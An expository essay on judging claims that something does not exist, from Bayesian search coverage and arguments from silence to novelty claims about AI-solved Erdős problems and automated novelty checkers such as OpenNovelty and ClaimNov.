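A trial is often recorded in more than one source, such as a register entry, a conference abstract and a paper. If three sources exist and a search has an independent 0.28 probability of missing each one, the probability that it misses all three is 0.28³, or about 0.02. If the search finds none, a prior probability of 0.9 that three such sources exist falls to 0.16.

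The misses may not be independent. If all three sources are in Japanese and the corpus is in English, either all three are outside the corpus or (if a translation policy changes, say) all three are inside it. If coverage of the group as a whole is 0.8, the chance of missing everything is at least 0.2, and the prior of 0.9 falls only to about 0.64. Sources that share an author, a publisher or a language are likely to be missing together, so the doctor should not count them as separate chances of discovery.

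Usually nobody knows how many sources a published trial would have. Suppose it is equally likely to have one source or three independent ones. If the trial was published but a search finds nothing, there is a 93% chance that it has only one source. Searches rule out well-documented trials much faster than obscure ones, so if the doctor's trial exists, it is probably hard to find.

### Estimating coverage

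Since reading the corpus cannot reveal what is outside it, the doctor has to estimate coverage indirectly.

One way to estimate coverage is a known-item test. The assistant could ask specialists to name trials of similar drugs in children and then check how many are in the corpus. If 40 of 50 are, coverage is about 80%, though with a sample this small it could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. If the assistant also runs its complete search for each of the 50 trials, the fraction it finds estimates coverage times recall, which is the only estimate needed for the formula. The estimate will be too high if the known trials are easier to find than the one the search might have missed. Specialists tend to remember large, well-publicised trials, and a database is more likely to include those than a small trial that everyone has forgotten.

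A second way, known as capture-recapture, comes from ecology. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, researchers catch some, mark them and release them. They then make a second catch and see what share of it has marks. To use the same method on documents, suppose two librarians search independently for published trials of similar drugs in children. Anna finds 60, Ben finds 50, and 40 trials are on both lists. Anna has therefore found 40 of Ben's 50, or 80%. If Ben's list is a fair sample of all the trials, Anna has found about 80% of them, so the total is about 60/0.8, or 75. In general, if the two searches find n₁ and n₂ items, with m in common:

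estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m = 60 × 50 / 40 = 75

Together the librarians have found 70 different trials, so about five are probably still missing.

This estimate depends on the assumption that the searches are independent. Suppose that another 30 trials appear only in Japanese journals, which neither librarian searched. The lists and the estimate of 75 would be the same, but the true total would be 105, and Anna would have found 57% of the trials, not 80%. Searchers with the same training, databases and languages will miss many of the same trials, so the method tends to overstate coverage. It can also understate coverage. If Anna had searched mainly registers and Ben mainly journals, their lists would overlap too little, and the estimate of the total would be too high.

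The formula also can't be applied directly to an absence claim. Both librarians found zero trials of the doctor's own drug, and 0 × 0 / 0 has no value. They can use the method only on similar drugs, and the doctor then has to assume that reports on the original drug are about as easy to find as reports on those.

Some sources publish a total to compare with the corpus. Razniewski and colleagues give the example of a text that states how many people have won the Nobel Prize in Physics. A program can compare that figure with the number of winners in a knowledge base. In medicine, a regulator might state in its annual report that it authorised 31 trials in children for a class of drugs. A corpus with reports on only 25 of them is incomplete, unless some of the 31 never started. Razniewski and colleagues also mention watching whether a collection is still growing. If every month of work adds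 new documents, more are probably missing, but a collection can also stop growing because people have stopped looking.

Another option is relative recall, which compares the corpus with another collection instead of with everything that exists. If a reference database has 100 relevant documents and the corpus has 90 of them, its relative recall is 90%. Anyone can calculate this, but documents missing from both collections don't affect it. If 200 relevant documents exist, the corpus in this example could have anywhere from 45% to 95% of them. Relative recall is a good estimate of coverage only if the reference database is a fair sample of what exists.

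### Absent from 3.4 billion documents

Jung and Gonen (2026) measured how often something missing from a very large corpus turned up elsewhere. Their paper, *PHANTOMBENCH*, tests whether language models admit to not recognising things that do not exist. To get thousands of plausible names for such things, they recombined parts of real ones, producing names such as "levamisole dermatitis" and "Dock Hill miners' strike". Some of these were bound to be real, so they looked up all 109,573 in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents with text up to 2023, and discarded the 31,001 that occurred in it. They treated the rest as non-existent, because real terms and events "tend to be documented somewhere", and kept 62,411 after some thinning.

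To check this assumption, they gave Gemini 2.5 Flash access to Google Search and asked it about 2,260 of the supposedly non-existent concepts. It flagged 104 (4.6%) as existing. It returned an error or no answer for another 150, so it flagged 4.9% of those it answered.

A flag does not prove that a concept exists. When asked without a search tool whether these concepts existed, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered as though they did for 3.3% of the terms and 10.4% of the named events and other entities, so some of the 104 may be the model's own mistakes. Google's index is also incomplete, so both searches probably missed some real concepts.

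Spelling was another source of error, because the lookup in Dolma ignored capitalization but otherwise found only exact matches. The researchers had a model write variants of each concept and found that 156 of the 2,260 concepts (6.9%) occurred in Dolma in another form. They regard this as an upper bound, since some variants have a different meaning. Of the 42 they checked by hand, 13 named a different concept. Missing a concept that Dolma contains under another spelling is a failure of recall, whereas concepts that only Google can find mostly reflect gaps in Dolma's coverage.

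These errors hardly matter for the benchmark. When Jung and Gonen removed the flagged concepts, the models' error rates changed by 0.34 percentage points on average. But for somebody who cares about a single concept, such as a doctor who has read "levamisole dermatitis" in a patient's notes, there is roughly a one-in-twenty chance that a name missing from Dolma is real.

That chance would be higher for questions where "yes" is more likely to begin with. If Google's 4.6% applies to all 78,572 names that were missing from Dolma, about 3,600 of them exist. Adding the 31,001 that Dolma contained gives about 34,600 real names, of which the Dolma search found about 90%. This estimate is rough because a string can occur in a document without naming anything. The prior was therefore about 0.32, the share of the original names that were real. With a prior of 0.9, the same search of 3.4 billion documents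 would leave about a 47% chance that a missing item exists.

### From "nobody wrote it" to "it is not so"

Even if the doctor knew that no document anywhere reports a trial in children, someone could still have run one without reporting it. Langlois and Seignobos listed the conditions that must hold before a historian can rule out an unreported event, and later writers have expressed those conditions as probabilities.

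Milstead, in *Religion and Arguments from Silence* (2018), describes a method that the philosopher Timothy McGrew published in 2014. The historian asks three questions about an author who does not mention an event:

1. If the event happened, how likely is it that the author noticed it?
2. If the author noticed it, how likely is it that the author recorded it?
3. If the author recorded it, how likely is it that the record survived and that historians know of it?

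Multiplying the three answers gives the chance that historians would have a record from this author if the event had happened. If each answer is 0.9, the product is about 0.73, and the silence raises the probability that the event did not happen from 0.5 to 0.79. If each answer is 0.67, the product is only 0.30 and the probability rises to just under 0.6, so the argument can be weak even when all three answers are fairly favourable.

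A source's silence is even weaker evidence when we know of it only through another source. Milstead's example is a nineteenth-century argument that Papias, a second-century bishop, did not know the Gospels of Luke and John, because the later historian Eusebius does not report that Papias mentioned them. If Papias did know them, we would learn this from Eusebius only if Papias noticed, recorded and passed down the fact, and Eusebius then did the same. The argument therefore depends on six probabilities. If each is 0.95, an initial probability of 0.5 that Papias did not know the Gospels rises to 0.79, but if each is 0.6, it rises only to about 0.51. A doctor who relies on an assistant that relies on review articles has a similar problem, because a trial can be left out at each stage.

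The same approach extends the formula from sources to trials. Let q be the probability, before the search, that a trial has taken place, and w the chance that somebody wrote it up. Assuming at most one report, an empty search leaves this probability:

P(trial took place | nothing found) = q(1 − wcs) / (1 − qwcs)

With q = 0.5, w = 0.7, c = 0.8 and s = 0.9, the result is 0.33. If the assistant could search every document without missing anything, c and s would be 1, but the result would fall only to 0.23. This weakens the objection to scoped claims a little, because even the open-world claim would not fully answer the doctor's question.

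### When silence is informative

Inferring that something is not so from a lack of evidence for it has a poor reputation in logic textbooks, whose standard example is "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't." Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argue that such examples are weak rather than unsound. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, explain that people reject the argument about ghosts because they doubt that any test could detect a ghost and already think ghosts unlikely. "This drug is safe, because no one has found any side effects" has much the same form but can be a good argument if the tests were thorough.

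The philosopher Douglas Walton compared good arguments of this kind with the way a database program infers "no" from a failed search. Philosophers call a source epistemically closed if it justifies this inference, as a complete timetable does. Hahn and colleagues add that closure comes in degrees. Suppose a colleague named Smith has not told the organiser of a staff picnic that he isn't coming. If nobody has replied, the organiser can't infer anything about Smith from this. If everybody has replied, Smith must have said yes, and if most people have replied, it is reasonable to guess that he did.

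They tested this by asking 72 students to rate, from 0 to 10, how convincing they found arguments based on a library catalogue, a newspaper archive, a train timetable and a hospital's medical notes. The ratings depended on how each record works. Students gave an average rating of 6.2 to the argument that a book was on the shelf because the catalogue did not list it as missing, but only 4.0 to the argument that it was not on the shelf because the catalogue did not list it as present. They also found all these arguments from silence less convincing than an explicit statement that the thing was there.

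How much silence reveals also depends on who is silent. Harris and colleagues gave 95 students an application from James, who wanted to study mathematics at university. Some read a reference from his maths teacher that described him only as punctual and smartly dressed, and on average they then rated him as less suitable than before. The same words from a tutor who met James once a term had no reliable effect. The teacher would have known whether James was good at maths and would have wanted to mention it, whereas the tutor might not have known. Likewise, a cardiology journal's silence about a trial in children reveals little.

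People use this reasoning every day, and the philosopher Sanford Goldberg named it in the title of a 2011 paper, *If that were true I would have heard about it by now*. On Goldberg's account, the inference depends on sources that reliably discover and publish news of the kind in question. The news must also have had time to come out and be likely to reach the person drawing the conclusion. Hundleby (2021), in *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure*, treats this as a special case of Walton's view, in which people close a question by discussing it, though someone who thinks "I would have heard" closes it with hardly any discussion.

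Concluding that something didn't happen because one hasn't heard about it is a mistake when sources tend to neglect that kind of news. A writer in the Illinois Times told a friend that extreme poverty worldwide had fallen significantly over two decades. The friend denied it because he thought he would have heard about it. The fall was real but had received relatively little news coverage. For a similar reason, most doctors could miss a trial in which a drug did nothing for children.

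The philosopher John Lange, whose 1966 article Milstead quotes, thought it would be "difficult, if not impossible" to determine these probabilities for a single historical event, and expected historians to go on relying on hunches. Milstead responds by trying the highest and lowest values that one could reasonably defend. For the doctor's drug, suppose these are 0.3 to 0.7 for the prior probability that a trial took place, 0.6 to 0.95 for the chance that somebody wrote it up, 0.5 to 0.9 for coverage, and 0.8 to 0.95 for recall. After an empty search, the probability that a trial took place is between 7% and 64%. The prior accounts for most of that range and recall for the least. The doctor would therefore learn more by asking a specialist how often companies test such drugs in children than by having the assistant search the July corpus again.

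## Novelty claims as a worked case

A researcher who writes "we are the first to prove this theorem" makes an open-world absence claim, namely that no document anywhere contains an earlier proof. The evidence is always a bounded search, often a few hours with a search engine plus whatever the researcher has already read. A patent examiner must record which patent classes the search covered, but a mathematician need not describe the search at all. Mathematics is still a good place to study such claims, because people can determine whether a proof is correct without knowing whether it is new.

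### Ten "open" problems

Paul Erdős published more than 1,500 papers and posed over a thousand unsolved problems in them and elsewhere. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom launched a website that collects these problems and marks each one "open" or "solved". According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), 685 of the site's 1,105 problems were open on October 31, 2025.

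One evening that month, Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing the site and thought problem 339 looked too easy to be open. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that Sawhney asked ChatGPT, which gave a reference to a published solution, and that Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find published solutions to nine more problems.

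eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) quotes three posts in which OpenAI staff described this work:

- Sébastien Bubeck wrote on October 12 that GPT-5 had "solved" problem 339 "by realizing it had been solved 20 years ago".
- Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had done the same for ten problems that were "listed as open".
- Kevin Weil, the company's vice president for science, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

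Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers he did not know about, and "open" on his site means only that he has not seen a paper that solves the problem. The OpenAI researchers deleted most of the posts and admitted the mistake, according to The Decoder.

One post described the problems as "listed as open", which was true because the claim covered only a list. The next post called them "previously unsolved", which is a claim about everything mathematicians have ever written. The ten papers that GPT-5 had just found refuted that broader claim, and the people involved already had those papers in front of them.

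The label is close to the weakest of the four statements, "our search returned nothing", but it omits the date, sources and search terms. Readers had misunderstood it before. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* notes that mathematicians have wasted a fair amount of effort on Erdős problems that someone had already solved.

### The Gemini study

A team led by Google DeepMind soon ran a research agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems on the list that were marked open in early December 2025 (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*). Aletheia's own checker passed 212 answers. Mathematicians could definitively grade 200 of these, and found 137 wrong and 63 correct. But 50 of the correct answers solved a version of the problem that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one, leaving 13 that solved the problem he meant.

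Eight of those 13 problems already had solutions in the literature. Aletheia had located the published solution for five of the eight. For the other three, it had worked out its own solution, and the team later found an older one. The remaining five solutions seemed to be new, though some answered only part of a problem.

The number of apparently new solutions was once nine. It fell as the team and outside experts searched further, always because of something they found in the literature, not a mistake in a proof. It seems to have fallen again since the January version of the paper. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* credits the study with solving four problems and finding old solutions to nine, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) also gives four. Feng and colleagues had expected something like this and called their classification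 "at best, an upper bound on novelty".

The older solutions that people have found to Erdős problems show how hard the search can be.

| Problem | Where the earlier solution was | Why a search might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 333 | A 1977 paper by Erdős | His papers are numerous and scattered |
| 397 | A 2012 test for selecting China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad | It was a contest question, not a research paper |
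| 707 | An example given by Marshall Hall in 1947 | Hall published it decades before Erdős posed the problem |
| 1089 | A passing remark in a 1981 paper | The authors seem not to have known that they had answered Erdős's question |

A search for "Erdős" and the words of the problem could easily miss the last two. Even the person who wrote the earlier solution can overlook it. In early 2026, eleven mathematicians set AI systems a challenge called First Proof, using problems they had solved but not published. They tested the questions on language models to check that the answers were not in the training data. Scientific American reports that a partial proof for one problem, which Martin Hairer had chosen, soon turned up in an archived copy of his personal website.

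Feng and colleagues think old solutions turn up so often because the AI solutions are simple. When mathematicians solve an obscure problem easily, they may mention it in passing or not publish it at all. So an AI system's success is a reason to suspect an earlier solution, because somebody has probably already solved the easy problems. Feng and colleagues find it "highly plausible" that people had also found the remaining solutions years ago and never published them. If so, the claim that nobody has solved a problem before could be false even if no document anywhere contains an earlier solution.

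An AI system such as Aletheia may also have seen an old solution during training and reproduced it without attribution, which Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism". They checked the logs of Aletheia's reasoning to make sure it had not copied the three rediscovered solutions directly, but the logs cannot rule out that it had learned them in training.

### Correct but not new

Many AI-generated proofs now come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Once Lean accepts a proof, nothing found in the literature can make it wrong. But the check doesn't test whether the proof is new, since a proof copied from a 1977 paper would also pass.

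GPT-5.2 Pro found a solution to Problem 397, and a tool called Aristotle formalized it in Lean. The solution was correct, but people then noticed that a Chinese contest question is nearly the same problem.

A claim about Problem 333 went wrong in a similar way. On Christmas morning in 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI-generated proof to Bloom's site. He wrote that "to the best of our knowledge" this was the first time a language model had solved a previously unsolved Erdős problem entirely by itself. According to Quanta Magazine, another user pointed to Erdős's 1977 paper within hours. Barreto asked everyone on the site to put more effort into searching the literature and said he had now "fallen for this twice".

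Less than two weeks later, Barreto and his friend Liam Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof. This is better evidence of novelty than the original claim about problem 333 had, because by then other people were looking for earlier proofs.

### Problems whose solution would have made news

In August 2026, Bloom helped build a test for AI systems from his list. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) contains 68 conjectures from the site's 652 open problems, and an AI system must prove or disprove each one in Lean. Bloom selected them for difficulty and interest, and required that a human solution to each would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Most had received much attention in recent decades.

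These criteria also make an overlooked solution less likely. Anyone who proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture, which dates from 1962 and is one of the 68, would have wanted to publish the proof, and specialists would have heard about it. The lack of a published proof is therefore much stronger evidence that none existed than it is for problem 1089. GPT-6 Astra later proved the conjecture with an argument that Adamczewski and Bloom call "surprisingly short and elegant", so a short proof does not always mean that somebody had already found it.

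Adamczewski and Bloom state that "no proof of any of the 68 conjectures was known as of August 2026". They sensibly limit this claim with the date and the word "known", but then conclude that a model trained only on earlier data "cannot have learned one". That conclusion is too strong, because the training data may have included a proof that no specialist noticed, as might have happened with the remark from 1981. This is improbable for famous conjectures.

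The test also gives the AI system a closed corpus to use offline, a copy of 476,000 mathematics papers from the preprint server arXiv, dated up to 2022. Somebody could check the claim that none of these papers proves a given conjecture. But arXiv opened in 1991, so the corpus probably contains none of the original sources from 1947, 1977 and 1981 in the table above.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the web page for the test, reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by October 29, 2026. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Once Lean accepts a proof, its correctness is settled, but establishing its novelty still requires a separate search for an older solution. The Gemini team found this search the longest and hardest part of its work, even though only 27 candidates remained. GPT-6 Astra had earlier proved one of the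 conjectures, problem 571, and Adamczewski and Bloom expect that even working out how that proof relates to existing research "will take some time".

### How OpenNovelty checks a paper

Since experts have so little time for such searches, several groups have tried to automate them. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenNovelty*, present a system that helps reviewers judge whether a paper submitted to a conference is new. It works in four steps:

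1. A language model reads the paper and extracts its main task and up to three claimed contributions. For each of these it writes a search query and two rewordings, which makes 6 to 12 queries in all.
2. An academic search engine, Wispaper, runs the queries. The system keeps only papers that the engine's verdict marks as a "perfect" match, removes duplicates, and takes the 50 highest-ranked papers for the main task and the top ten for each contribution.
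3. The model compares the submitted paper with each of the candidates for the contributions, normally using the full text of both. For every contribution it answers "can refute", "cannot refute" or "unclear". If it answers "can refute", it must quote passages from both papers, and a program checks that the quotations are real.
4. A template turns the results into a report.

The worked example is a paper about training AI agents for long tasks, which claims three contributions.

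| Stage | Main task | Three contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Papers retrieved | 774 | 1,554 |
| Marked as a perfect match | 210 | 336 |
| After removing duplicates | 163 | – |
| Highest-ranked papers kept | 50 | 30 |

Seven papers were in both final groups, so the 2,328 search results yielded 73 different papers. The 30 in the last column matter most, because the system tests the claimed contributions only against those. It left out 306 results that had counted as perfect matches, any of which could have described the same contribution earlier. Results that the engine rated "partial" matches could not be selected.

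Zhang and colleagues warn that "cannot refute" describes only the papers that the search retrieved, and that an earlier paper with the same contribution may exist elsewhere. They also list likely gaps, such as very recent preprints, papers in other languages and specialist archives. They instruct the model to write "Among 30 candidates examined..." instead of "prior work shows...", which is good wording because it limits the claim to the papers examined. But the same instructions forbid "hard counts of papers/contributions", so a model that obeyed this rule would have to leave out the 30.

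Two other rules make a paper look more novel than the evidence justifies. If the system can't verify the quotations behind a "can refute" answer, it changes the answer to "cannot refute". It also counts "unclear" together with "cannot refute" in its statistics. Zhang and colleagues defend the first rule by arguing that a false accusation harms an author more than a missed precedent does. That is reasonable for peer review, but treating these cases as evidence that no precedent exists is a form of over-closure, and someone who wants to know whether the work has a precedent should see them listed as unresolved.

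Zhang and colleagues ran the system on more than 500 conference submissions but had not yet measured how often it misses earlier work. They plan to measure this on papers whose reviewers named a specific precedent. Until then, "among 30 candidates examined" gives the size of the search but not its reliability.

Tian and Liang (2026), in *NoveltyScope*, describe a similar system that searches a fixed collection of 1,167 records, so anyone with the same collection can repeat the search. In their example, the system finds nothing to refute one contribution, and they note that this result is "limited to these ten candidates". They also instruct the model not to treat a missing refutation as evidence of novelty. Ignoring a failed search does little harm here because the collection is so small that the search provides only weak evidence.

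A different approach is to have the system argue against novelty. In *pAI/MSc*, a system that drafts research papers, one agent assumes that the main claim is already known and looks for evidence that it is. Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio (2026) designed it to label each claim open, partial, known, or known in an equivalent form. If the agent finds that a claim is known, the system must reformulate the claim or show that the older result does not cover it. The agent plays the same role as the paid rival who looks for a counterexample but costs less, and it should improve the search. But the "open" label it gives to surviving claims has the same limitation as the label on Bloom's site. Abdelmoneum and colleagues acknowledge this. They call judgements of novelty "open-world judgments" and leave them to people.

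### Taking the source out of the pool

In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often automatic checks recognise old work. They were interested in "AI scientist" systems, which generate research ideas and discard those that seem to have been done already. Their own check, ClaimNov, splits a proposal into a few claims and finds the most similar claims in a pool of earlier papers. It then rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one, and a stronger model uses these ratings to decide whether the proposal is new.

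To test ClaimNov, researchers had a language model disguise each of 95 recent papers as four new research proposals. The lightest disguise changed only the voice. The heaviest rebuilt the argument from a different theoretical starting point. For each of the 380 proposals, the pool contained the source paper and up to 19 similar papers. ClaimNov rejected 367 of the proposals, or 97%, and named the right source for 366.

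Liu and colleagues then removed the source from each pool and ran the test again with the same proposals. This changed the right answer, because "new" in this test means "not covered by any paper in the pool". The questions about conference titles were similar, since their answer depended on whether the list was complete. If a check rejects a proposal both times, its verdict does not depend on the evidence in the pool.

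They also tested the checks on 400 AI-generated ideas that researchers later partly carried out. A good check should accept these ideas. The table compares ClaimNov with an imitation of OpenNovelty, the checks from two AI scientist systems (CoI-Agent and AI Scientist v1), and a check by Si and colleagues.

| Check | Disguised papers rejected, source in pool | Rejected, source removed | Later ideas wrongly rejected |
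|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimNov | 367 of 380 | 18 of 380 | 1.5% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| OpenNovelty imitation | 379 | 38 | 11.5% |
| AI Scientist v1 | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| Si and colleagues | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |

The check by Si and colleagues caught every copy, but only because it rejected nearly everything. ClaimNov clearly uses the evidence it has.

The second column also shows that ClaimNov accepted 362 disguised copies of published papers as novel when their sources were removed from the pool. The test counts these answers as correct, which they are relative to the pool. But an AI scientist that used ClaimNov with a database lacking those papers would have repeated published work.

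The 97% therefore measures how well ClaimNov recognises a source it has been given. In the open literature, a search must first find the source among millions of papers. If the search succeeded 60% of the time, ClaimNov would catch only about 58% of copies (0.6 × 0.97). The test barely measures this search step, since ClaimNov retrieves up to ten matches from a pool of at most 20 papers. Liu and colleagues say that fixed pools limit what they can learn about retrieval.

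Finding a precedent can be difficult even in a small pool when it covers only one of a proposal's contributions. In another test, Liu and colleagues used 160 proposals based on conference submissions for which a reviewer had named an earlier paper. ClaimNov ranked that paper first in a pool of about 20 only 21% of the time. Choosing the paper most similar to the whole proposal found it 37% of the time.

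The 1.5% false-alarm rate also depends on a limited search. A language model judged whether each idea was new by comparing it with the eight most similar papers in a pool that typically held 174. If the only precedent ranked ninth, the idea would be wrongly labeled new, and ClaimNov's correct answer that it was not new would count as a false alarm.

### Rewriting a claim to be first

Suppose an AI company wants to announce that "our model has found the first solution to a problem that Erdős posed in 1975". Lean has accepted the proof, and a search for an older solution has found nothing. The company and its search are invented, but the test problems below are real.

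To estimate what the search could have missed, the company needs old solutions that people are known to have overlooked. GPT-5 found ten in October 2025, and the January version of the Gemini study lists eight more, for different problems. The company runs the same search procedure on all 18. It blocks Bloom's site and everything published since October 1, 2025, because they would reveal the answers, and it uses a model that finished training before that date. If the procedure finds 14 of the 18, the estimated share of overlooked solutions it finds is about 78%, though with so few test cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 94%.

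The company also needs a prior probability that an older solution exists. Aletheia worked out eight meaningful solutions itself, and by the later count about four of them had precedents, so one half is a reasonable starting point. An empty search then lowers the probability to about 18%, or to somewhere between 6% and 32% if one allows for the uncertainty in the test. The company could write:

> Our model has solved a problem that Erdős posed in 1975, and Lean has accepted the proof. None of the 4,100 documents in the November collection, which we searched on November 20, 2026, contains an earlier solution. The collection contains no contest questions and few papers in Hungarian, Russian or Chinese. Using the same search procedure, we found 14 of 18 old solutions to other Erdős problems that mathematicians had overlooked. We think there is roughly a one-in-five chance that somebody published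 a solution before us.

One in five may still be too low, because all 18 of the test solutions are ones that somebody eventually found.
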